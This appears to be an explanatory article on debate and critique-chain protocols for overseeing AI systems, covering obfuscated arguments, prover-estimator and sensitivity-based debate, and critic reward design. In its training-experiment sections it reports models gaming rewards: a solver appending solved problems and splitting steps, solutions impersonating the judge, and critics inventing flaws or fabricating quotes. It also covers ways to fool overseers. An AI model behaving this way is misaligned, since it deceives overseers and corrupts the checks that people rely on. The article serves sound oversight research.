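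Bob doesn't need to find the faulty step if he can refute the conclusion directly. If Alice offers a thousand-step argument that the averaging function never crashes, he can show the crash by running the function on an empty list. Obfuscation is dangerous when Bob knows the conclusion is wrong but can't demonstrate why to the judge.

### Why can't the judge tell honest arguments apart?

An honest argument can also be long, and a single mistake might undermine it. A dishonest opponent can then say it probably contains an error, without being able to point to one. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doubts. Every step she checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step she checks in the dishonest one.

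Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a 1,000-step argument is flawed, and she checks ten steps at random. If a flawed argument has only one bad step, it will pass all ten checks 99% of the time, so a pass would lower her estimate only to 49.7%. But if the argument is so robust that its conclusion can fail only when a fifth of the steps are wrong, a failed argument would pass all ten checks only about 11% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance of failure to about 10%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust large arguments only if they are robust in this way, or small enough for debaters to find a single flaw.

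They don't think that RSA-2048 itself would fool a careful judge. Bob could explain that checking a short proof of a standard test is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. Alice would probably have found any mistake in his proof, so her failure to name one supports him. Her argument does contain a bad range, but Bob would almost certainly miss it, so his failure to find it doesn't support her. In the silence calculation, Alice's miss rate for Bob's proof is low, while Bob's miss rate for her argument is close to 100%.

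The physics questions in Barnes and Christiano's human debates were harder. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one. The honest arguments were unwieldy too. Two examples had about 30 points each with less than half of the argument written. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single point, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 60 points can be only about 55% sure that all of them are right, if her doubts about them are independent.

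An honest expert's confidence may also rest on experience that she can't convey to the judge, such as a sense of which approaches to a problem are sound. The long argument she writes out instead may contain a mistake she can't find. A commenter on the post suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument looks suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the reasons for suspicion might rest on the same kind of experience.

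### Long arguments in critique chains

An obfuscated argument is at least as much of a problem for a critique chain as for a debate. A critic that can't find the faulty step can honestly write "I found no error", which could mislead the judge if she takes it as approval, or "one of these steps must be wrong", which gives the C2 writer no particular step to check. A C2 writer whose only job is to confirm specific flaws, like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, may well reject the second report as unsupported.

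DeepSeek's labelling rule would then mark the argument correct. In a debate, the same argument might produce a draw, and the judge would at least know that Bob disputes the conclusion. A chain can preserve that information if the designer allows a third verdict, "not established", for arguments in which the critics would probably have missed a flaw. Developers could estimate that probability by planting errors in similar arguments and counting how many the critics find. The estimate will be too low if planted errors are easier to find than natural ones.

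Breaking an argument into parts can help critics find flaws they would otherwise miss. Barkallah and colleagues have a model rewrite a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof, and check every module separately. On 100 research papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected, this method found considerably more of the errors than checking the whole paper at once. But short modules help only if a critic can check each one. Alice's argument about RSA-2048 already consists of short, clear claims, and nobody can check the ones that cover a large range.

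Those claims are weak in a different way, because Alice hasn't proved them. DeepSeek's verifier is instructed to give 0 to a proof with severe omissions, so it could reject her argument by pointing out that she never showed there was no factor below X. A C2 writer can confirm that specific objection by reading what she wrote. Requiring a proof of every step therefore lets a critic defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the false step, as long as the argument has such a gap.

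The rule suits mathematics, where authors expect to prove each step. In other fields, it would reject a correct diagnosis from an experienced doctor or a sound judgment from an engineer who can't justify every step to a layperson. Newer debate protocols, including the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to defeat obfuscated arguments without requiring a complete proof.

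## Which debate rules could a critique chain adopt?

A critique chain could adopt most of the rules researchers have added to debate since 2018, but some work only if the critics have something to lose. Each rule blocks a particular way for a dishonest speaker to win. Researchers designed the rules for two opponents, so the last column of the table is inferred, not tested.

| Rule | Problem it addresses | What a critique chain would need |
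|---|---|---|
| Pursue one claim at a time | A speaker dodges the weak point | Critiques that name one claim, which the next level must address |
| Question a saved copy of the speaker | A speaker changes what an earlier statement meant | A copy of each writer, saved when it wrote |
| Pay to continue | A speaker returns to the same question forever | Critics with a score to spend |
| Score stated probabilities | Exaggerated confidence wins | Critics that state probabilities, and outcomes to score them against |
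| Write out every step | The honest side needs far more computing power than the liar | An answer with complete working, and a separate critic that gains by finding a bad step |
| Put a probability on every subclaim | The critic knows there is an error but can't find it | A critic that can express doubt without naming a flaw |
| Reject fragile arguments and check the others at random | The same problem | A right to object that an argument is fragile, and a random choice of what to examine |

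### Four rules from debates between people

Barnes and Christiano developed the first four rules because dishonest debaters in their experiments avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Under these rules, each debater had to state a set of claims, and the other could object to them. The debate then continued on a single claim and the objection to it, and whoever won the final round won the debate.

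*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a code review that shows how this narrows a dispute. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer disputes a step that calls a library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge now has to check only the version number.

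Under this rule, a debater can make claims that are each true but misleading together, leaving the opponent no false claim to pursue. Barnes and Christiano therefore let debaters pursue one extra question in every round: whether the claims made so far favour one answer over the other.

A critique chain could easily adopt both parts. Each critic would name one claim, or the extra question, and the next level would have to address it. The main risk is that a critic will choose its claim badly, since a neutral critic loses nothing by pursuing the vague variable name instead of the crash on an empty list.

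Debaters also exploited ambiguity. Suppose Alice says that callers never pass an empty list. When Bob finds a product page that does, she replies that by "callers" she meant the company's internal tools. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the debate the questions relate to. Bob can ask Alice's copy whether "callers" includes the product page. If it says yes, Alice's claim is false, and if it says no, her defence doesn't cover the page. Human debaters can't copy themselves, so a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers for them.

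Questioning a copy of the answer's writer suits critique chains well, because the writer otherwise has no further part in the exchange. A designer can create the copy by giving the same model only the text it had when it wrote the answer. The C2 writer could then ask the copy what the answer meant before judging a critique of it. However, a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single inconsistent reply is weak evidence of dishonesty.

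The third rule stops a dishonest debater from stalling. If the protocol chooses at random who picks the next claim, he can pick the same question every time he is chosen, and the debate may never reach a claim that the judge can settle. Barnes and Christiano let debaters continue only by giving up a small part of their score. If neither does, the debate ends. If one does, that debater picks the next claim, and if both do, the protocol chooses one of them at random to pick it.

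A critique chain could let critics give up points to add levels, instead of fixing the number of levels in advance. Suppose a critic earns one point if its objection succeeds and loses a tenth of a point for each level it adds. It should add a level only if it expects this to raise its chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. This would save the judge from reading levels that nobody expects to matter. Neutral critics have no points to give up, though, so the designer would first have to give them a stake.

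The fourth rule changes how debaters earn points for stating probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever turns out closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead used a proper scoring rule, under which a speaker gets the best average score by stating its real belief. Their rule compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two debaters gave to what actually happened. The dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or 0.02, if the claim is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or 5.30, if it is false. On average, exaggerating costs him

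0.02 × 5.30 − 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.09.

Debaters also have to state how their probabilities depend on each other. Suppose Alice makes two claims, and Bob knows that exactly one is false but not which. If he gives each a 50% chance of being true, a judge who treats them as independent will think there is a 25% chance that both are true. Under the rule, Bob also has to say that if the first claim is true, the second has no chance of being true, so the judge can see that they can't both be true.

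Scoring critics on their stated confidence doesn't require an opponent, so a one-sided critique chain could use it. Each critic would state how sure it is of a flaw, and a critic that gave 90% would lose more points for being wrong than one that gave 55%. A developer can score these statements directly when she knows whether the answer is correct. For new answers, she can only score them against the judge's ruling, which would reward critics for predicting the judge.

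### Writing out every step

The first four rules didn't stop obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a faulty step that neither side can locate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid them by having Alice write out every step of her argument. Bob then names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The amount of human judgment needed stays fixed however long the argument becomes.

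They also extended the method to questions that people disagree about. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and tells Alice to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find such a flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at that study alone. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

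This version needs an extra condition because small errors can add up. If an argument has a thousand steps and each probability is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the conclusion could be badly wrong even though no single step looks suspicious. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that a small change in people's judgments changes the final probability by at most K times as much. The number of ratings needed then depends on K rather than on the argument's length. With K = 1 and the constants in their protocol, checking one disputed step still takes about 20 million ratings. That makes the protocol impractical as written, but constants in proofs like this are often much larger than necessary, so a practical version may need far fewer ratings.

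To adopt the simpler version, a critique chain would have to require complete working, forbid general complaints and give the critic a reason to search every step. The rule doesn't help if the critic can't recognise the faulty step.

The bigger burden is writing everything down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that, for a large change to a program, the programmer would have to document how and why every piece of code works. Some problems may have no complete argument that people could check in a reasonable time, even when an AI system can solve them.

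### Putting a probability on every subclaim

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which doesn't require the complete argument. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, doesn't have to find a false one and only has to state how likely each is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the claim in question is true.
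2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob states how likely the subclaims are to be true, including which are likely to be true or false together.
4. If these probabilities imply a different figure for the original claim, Alice gains the difference if she predicted its direction and loses it if she predicted the opposite.
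5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

The earlier argument about RSA-2048, the product of two unknown primes, shows how this changes the outcome. Alice says that the number has no prime factors other than itself. Bob has run a standard test and gives her claim a probability of zero. She splits it into "no factor below X" and "no factor above X". Bob gives each a 50% chance and says that they can't both be true, which still implies zero for the original claim. In the original format, Bob lost because he couldn't find the false half. To gain anything here, Alice has to say which 50% is too low, and she doesn't know either, so on average she gains nothing.

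Bob can't win against a sound argument just by doubting everything. Suppose Alice claims that the averaging function returns 1.5 for the numbers 1 and 2, and Bob gives this a 50% chance. She picks that subclaim and says his probability is too low. The judge runs the function, which returns 1.5, and Alice scores the difference between Bob's 50% and 100%.

But Bob can spread his doubt across so many subclaims that Alice has little to gain from any one of them. Suppose her claim depends on 100 subclaims, all of which are true. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false. Each probability is off by only one percentage point, but if one subclaim is false, Alice's claim must be false too.

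The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. In the example with 100 subclaims, errors of 1% changed the conclusion's probability by 100%, so ρ is at least 100. If her claim instead depends on whether most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4, so errors of 1% can change the conclusion's probability by at most 4%.

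If all of Alice's arguments are unstable, she may lose even when she is right, so the protocol may reject correct answers. Its protection against incorrect answers doesn't depend on stability, because a Bob with somewhat more computing power than Alice can still win on average against false claims.

The guarantee covers the average over many questions, not each one. It also depends on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best response to it, so Bob may need a different strategy for each Alice. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has in practice. The bound on his size grows eightfold with each added subclaim, so the factor passes a billion at ten subclaims. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability in an earlier version.

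The only attempt to train this protocol with results so far is discouraging, but it is weak evidence. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one as prover and one as estimator, on reading questions. They report that the prover learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or the exchange became uninformative, and that truthful reasoning didn't emerge. They blame a mismatch between the game's equilibrium and what training can find, and they don't think small models are the whole explanation. But their estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability before training, and they trained it to be accurate instead of using the original protocol's zero-sum reward. Their result shows that a small model can fail at this game, and larger models might do better.

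A critique chain could adopt the exchange without the full reward system. The first critic would estimate the probability that each part of the answer is correct. The C2 writer would name one probability that looks wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the judge would check that part. A critic that suspects a flaw but can't find it could then express its doubt as a probability, which is more useful than writing "no error found". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests getting such probabilities by sampling a model several times or by using the probabilities it assigns to the words of its reply. The critic would still need to be scored, because otherwise it could avoid the work by giving every part 50%.

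### Objecting that an argument is fragile

In 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. It handles the same class of problems, but Bob doesn't estimate any probabilities. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim is true if most of these papers are sound and support it". The debate then goes as follows:

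1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her answers don't add up to her original claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from his calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it by splitting it again.
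5. After a fixed number of splits, the judge checks the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support her claim, so a majority does. If at most half really support it, she wrongly counted at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one of the papers she counted at random. His chance of picking a wrongly counted one is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4, even if he has no idea which ones they are.

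If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her claim, one false paper among the 50 is enough to overturn the majority. Someone who checks one of the 50 at random might find it only once in 50 tries. Bob can instead object that the argument is too fragile, and Alice loses without anyone checking a paper.

Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The measure of fragility, called fractional block sensitivity or ρ, is the smallest possible total weight across all subclaims. Using the weights that give this minimum, Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim.

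A majority of 99 papers is 50. If Alice counts 66 as support, at least 17 of them must be false to overturn her claim. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the others zero, for a total of 66/17.

| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Chance that one pick finds a false subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
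| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| All 99 steps of a proof are right | 1 | 99 | at least 1% |

Li and colleagues show that this sensitivity is the same quantity as ρ in the stability condition. Both protocols therefore accept the same kinds of argument.

Each further split reduces Bob's chance of following a false claim down to the final subclaims. With 99 subclaims per split, a sensitivity of 4 and three splits, he has at least a (1/4)³, or 1/64, chance of catching a false answer. A full search would have to cover 99³, or 970,299, final subclaims.

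A lying Alice might therefore have a 98% chance of escaping in a single run, so the protocol must be repeated to be reliable. About 293 runs give a 99% chance of catching her at least once, which is still far less work than a full search. An honest Alice who knows all the answers wins every run, so in theory a single loss proves her wrong.

That last inference depends on a judge who never makes mistakes. If she misjudges 1% of final subclaims at random, an honest Alice would lose at least once in 293 runs about 95% of the time. The designer would therefore have to count Alice's losses. An honest Alice would lose about three runs and a dishonest one could lose as few as seven, so telling them apart reliably would take many more runs.

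The limit on sensitivity doesn't by itself rule out every obfuscated argument. Alice's claim about RSA-2048 splits into two parts that must both be true, so its sensitivity is only 2. But it would take about a thousand splits to reach a single number that the judge could test, and Bob would almost never pick the false half every time. A designer would also need a rule that Alice loses if the judge can't check the last subclaim.

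The guarantees for honest play are stronger here than in prover-estimator debate. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument wins whatever Bob does, and an honest Bob can catch a false claim with the stated probability whatever Alice does. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant. These guarantees hold for every question, not just on average.

This protocol may be the best fit for a one-sided critique chain, because Bob doesn't need to try to win. He only calculates the sensitivity and draws a random number, and an ordinary program could do both for a simple rule such as a majority vote. The answer would need to list its subclaims and state how they combine, and the next writer would need to defend the subclaim that the program picked. If a critic instead picked whichever subclaim looked interesting, the guarantee would no longer hold, because Alice could hide her false subclaims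 among those that look uninteresting.

A separate critic with a stake could still look for flaws on its own alongside the random checks, much as a tax office audits some people at random and others because something looks wrong. Li and colleagues raise the related question of whether a protocol could do better by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### Why the judge can't get by with fewer checks

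Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better without further assumptions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the argument has d levels, a judge who makes m checks can improve her ability to tell a true claim from a false one by at most m/ρᵈ. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both cases, she therefore needs at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

checks. For a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, being right 90% of the time takes at least 0.8 × 64, or 52 checks. Repeating the random protocol reaches the same reliability with 147. The bound holds even if Bob is completely honest and the judge can see the whole argument.

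The proof assumes that the final subclaims are all different questions, since otherwise one check could settle several. It also treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that the only way to learn a person's answer to a question is to ask. If people's answers followed a known pattern, a protocol could infer some of them from others.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) take this approach without an opponent. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Their proofs use a single model, so they are relevant to one-sided chains. But according to Li and colleagues, the proofs need either an argument that still holds when a small fraction of the judgments are wrong, or judgments with a simple algebraic structure. The first condition is a version of the stability requirement, and there is no reason to expect human opinions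 to meet the second. Removing the opponent therefore doesn't make fragile arguments easier to check.

### Do real questions have stable arguments?

Prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues are useful only if honest speakers can usually find stable arguments. Beth Barnes doubts that they can. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, she praised the technical work but said it shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples from her human debates. The difficulty in those debates was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting both.

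She also suggested, more hopefully, that the honest debaters in those experiments may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. But she thought it was easy to find cases where no such argument exists. One example, from Paul Christiano, is a model that learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. It may translate a sentence correctly but be unable to give a person compact evidence that the translation is right. Barnes said such cases might be rare.

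Some important tasks seem inherently fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivated doubly-efficient debate with the example of legal contracts, where a single misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions. "This contract has no errors" is true only if every clause is right, so a contract with 200 clauses has a sensitivity of 200. Mathematical proofs are fragile in the same way, as is the claim that a function works on every possible list. A chain that rejects fragile arguments would reject all of these, however good they were.

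*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests using Lean for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. For code, the programmer could provide enough tests that the case for the program doesn't depend on any one of them. This seems sensible but leaves gaps, since most contracts aren't formal mathematics and a body of tests can still leave out the empty list.

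Evidence can also be less independent than it looks. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post that its author says no specialist has checked, describes a flaw that makes every piece of evidence fail together, such as one bad dataset behind 66 papers. Adding papers then gives no extra protection. The current definition of stability allows for this, because it doesn't assume that errors are independent. Random checks should do well here, since each of the 66 papers is a false subclaim, but the judge has to recognise the bad dataset from the one paper she reads.

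How often stable arguments exist is a question for experiments. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau proposed having debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so checking each step wouldn't show which proof the textbook uses. The honest debater would have to argue that one proof is more natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence could support that. Irving wanted larger and more careful experiments with people, because he thought most studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a standard of getting the right answer very reliably instead of narrowly beating a baseline.

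## Which protocol rewards honest critics in training?

A model that criticises honestly when a developer prompts it may stop doing so during training, which reinforces whatever behaviour is rewarded. A critic's reward can depend on the judge's approval, another critic's approval or an opponent's defeat, and each encourages a different kind of dishonesty.

| Reward | Dishonest strategy that pays | What removes it |
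|---|---|---|
| The critic earns a point when the judge accepts its objection | Invented flaws and trivial complaints | Penalties for rejected objections, more credit for serious flaws, and raters who already know some of the flaws |
| The critic earns a point when the critic above approves, and so on up the chain | Approving each other's work whatever it says | Marking the higher critic against known answers |
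| Alice earns r, the judge's chance of siding with her, and Bob earns 1 − r | Persuasive falsehood | An opponent who can refute it, and a judge who can follow the refutation |

### Paying a critic to persuade the judge

Suppose a critic earns one point when the judge accepts its objection and nothing otherwise. If the answer has no flaw, an honest critic earns nothing, while a critic that invents a flaw earns 0.2 points on average if the judge accepts one in five invented flaws. Critics therefore learn in training to object every time.

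Penalizing rejected objections can discourage critics from inventing flaws. If a critic gains one point for each accepted objection and loses k points for each rejected one, inventing a flaw earns f − k(1 − f) points on average, where f is the chance that the judge believes it. With f = 0.2, this average is negative for any penalty above 0.25 points. But too large a penalty also discourages critics from raising flaws they honestly suspect. If the judge accepts every real flaw, a critic that is 30% sure of one can expect the judge to accept its objection 44% of the time. With a one-point penalty, the critic loses 0.12 points on average by objecting, so it stays silent.

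Penalties don't discourage trivial complaints. The judge will agree that `numbers` is a vague name for a list, so that objection earns a full point at no risk, while finding the crash on an empty list takes effort. The designer has to reward critics more for finding serious flaws and needs a way to tell when a critique has left one out.

OpenAI's solution was to plant bugs for the critic to find. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, recorded each bug, and then rated several critiques of each altered program. The team trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT to score well on it. Because the contractors knew of at least one real bug in each program, they could mark down a critique that missed it. Critics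 trained without planted bugs did much worse on the team's automated tests, perhaps because raters agreed less about which critique was better.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time when the team had planted the bugs, and 63% of the time when the bugs had arisen naturally. The lower figure is a better guide to real use, because CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs. It is still an imperfect guide, because the natural bugs were ones that a person had already caught.

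Training reduced invented flaws but didn't eliminate them. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs and raised fewer trivial points than ChatGPT did when asked for critiques, but many more than human reviewers. Critiques with more claims caught more real bugs and also contained more false ones. The team could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and picking the one with the highest value of

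predicted rating + b × number of passages criticised,

where a larger b favours longer critiques. They didn't know which setting would work best for training other models. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, partly because they often deleted its comments. In effect, they did the work of a C2 writer.

### Paying a critic for another critic's approval

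Human editors are expensive, so a designer might have a C2 writer mark the first critique, a C3 writer mark the C2, and so on. Suppose each critic earns a point when the critic above approves of its work, and every critic has learned to approve objections and mark down anyone who rejects them. A first critique that falsely claims the averaging function rounds down then earns its point. A C2 writer that rejected the claim would lose its own point, because the C3 writer would mark the rejection as a mistake. No critic can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Honest marking can also be stable in this way, but it takes more work for the same reward.

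Spot checks can break this arrangement. Suppose an expert replaces the C3 writer for a share q of the C2s. She gives one point for a correct ruling and takes away L points for approving an invented flaw. Approving one then earns (1 − q) − qL on average, and rejecting it earns q, so honesty pays when

q > 1/(2 + L).

She has to mark more than half of the C2s if there is no penalty, but just over a tenth if the penalty is eight points. If she recognises only half of the invented flaws, she has to mark twice as many.

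An experiment by Rahman and colleagues shows how agreement can fail as a reward. They had a maths model solve each problem 16 times and rewarded the solutions that matched its most common answer. At first, it did about as well as a model trained on known answers. After 150 training steps, its accuracy collapsed because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The model wrote solutions, not critiques, but critics rewarded for agreeing with each other have the same incentive.

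In their main experiment, the critics received no reward. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each step of many solutions, and a smaller model learned to imitate the checks, becoming a process reward model, which scores a solution step by step. Some of the checks included the C2 described earlier, and others came from a majority vote of 16 checks on each step. On a test of finding errors, scored out of 100, every method improved on a single check by at least 1.9 points. Voting on each step scored highest, at 67.5, compared with 63.9 for a single check.

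The team therefore used reward models built from votes, not C2s, to train a 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems. It averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the same model trained on known answers. This is good evidence that automated checking can provide a useful reward for maths, but the experiment didn't test whether rewarding critics for a C2's approval makes them honest.

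The solver also learned to cheat. In runs without strict format rules, it appended an unrelated problem it had already solved, and the reward model marked that instead. In another version, the reward was

0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (verdict on the whole solution).

The solver responded by splitting simple operations into many small steps. A failed solution with one bad step out of four gets a reward of 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30, while one with one bad step out of forty gets 0.39. The version that reached 47.4% used only the overall verdict, so adding steps did not directly increase the reward.

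Kong and colleagues did reward a critic according to a C2, but the C2 came from a meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, that had an expert's notes on each proof. The meta-verifier gave each critique one of four scores, which became the critic's reward. It had no incentive to approve a bad critique, and it agreed with experts' assessments 96.7% of the time.

The notes matter because a critic can reject a bad proof for the wrong reason. On the team's benchmark, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its explanation also had to match the expert's. A reward for the verdict alone would have given full credit for the roughly one quarter of correct rejections whose explanations didn't match. GPT-5.5 also rejected valid proofs 95 times. In 94 of those cases it was too strict, for instance by treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation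 as a serious error.

The mix of training examples also affected how often the critic objected, because a critic that rarely sees a good answer in training learns that objecting is usually safe. After the team added difficult proofs, most of them invalid, the critic rejected 79.8% of invalid proofs, up from 72.1%, but accepted only 56.8% of valid ones, down from 66.1%. The team then added about 1,200 corrected proofs, and the critic accepted 81.4% of valid proofs while rejecting slightly fewer invalid ones, 77.0%. These figures come from only 94 test proofs.

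### Paying debaters to beat each other

In a single debate, Alice (the proposer) and Bob (the critic) can't both gain by approving each other's work, because their rewards always add up to 1. But when Alice's answer is right, proposer-critic debate still rewards Bob for lying. If he concedes, the judge sides with Alice 95% of the time and his average reward is 0.05. If he invents a flaw, the judge sides with Alice only 80% of the time and his average reward rises to 0.20.

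It can still reward an honest answer. If right answers survive Bob's best attack 80% of the time and wrong ones survive it 30% of the time, Alice does better by being right. More generally, winning and honesty coincide for her when

min r(true answer, attack) > min r(false answer, attack)

for every false answer, where each minimum covers all the attacks Bob could make. Debate's central premise, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, is a reason to expect this inequality to hold. It means that Bob's real objections to a false answer should do more damage than his lies about a true one.

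Irving and colleagues hope that, if the premise is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can once neither can gain by changing strategy. In their game, both sides may give the same answer, so neither has to attack the truth. Training must also reach that state and remain there. Debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to respond to a liar, and then lose when one appears.

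### What debaters learned in training

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear success with trained debaters. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model debated reading questions about stories the judge could not see. Each copy defended an assigned answer over two rounds of simultaneous speeches. For each turn in training, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the debate from each one. The model then learned to favour the speech that left a GPT-4 judge more confident in the model's assigned answer.

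On 433 test questions, debate training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while similar training for consultants made no clear difference. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before this training. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. Debaters' win rates with this judge and a different one had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned the quirks of one judge, while the debaters had learned to argue in ways that are more generally convincing.

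However, these debaters didn't choose which answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether training makes a model give honest answers. Rebuttal also doesn't explain much of the benefit. Across all stages of training, judges were 77% accurate after debate and 75% after reading two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. Debates with one speech per side, which left no chance for rebuttal, worked as well as those with two.

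*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* let Alice write her own answer. One model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice and Bob on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution and received no training. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The experimenters used the known answers only to measure the results.

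Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers. The difference after the peak mattered more. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak, which is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

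Bob didn't become honest, though. The experimenters told one version of him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only significant flaws, and told another to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, both behaved the same way, pointing out real gaps, quibbling over ambiguities in the question and rarely conceding. Against a weakened judge, Bob made up quotes from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Telling a critic to be fair evidently has little effect when training rewards it more for winning.

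The experimenters also used the known answers to reward Bob directly for honesty. He learned to say accurately whether a solution was right when that was all he had to do, but he improved slowly when he had to bring the judge to the right verdict. An honest critic may therefore recognise an error but fail to convince the judge. Preliminary debates with an untrained critic did no better than training Alice without a critic, so it seems important that Bob learned alongside her.

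The same paper describes a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. This experiment used a different model on easier problems and limited the model's hidden reasoning to 768 tokens, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Gould and colleagues selected the best of several arguments as a substitute for training. They found that a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic through self-play added little.

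### Which assumptions does a critique chain share?

A safety case lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. It depends on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
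2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind. The table lists the argument's assumptions, and its last column is an inference about critique chains.

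| Assumption | Why debate needs it | Does a critique chain need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence: training has found a near-optimal strategy for each side | A weak critic lets false answers win | Yes, if critics train for a reward. Otherwise, the developer needs to measure how many flaws they catch |
| Exploration: models don't avoid strategies that would earn more | A debater could withhold a good counterargument | Yes, because a critic could withhold a type of flaw |
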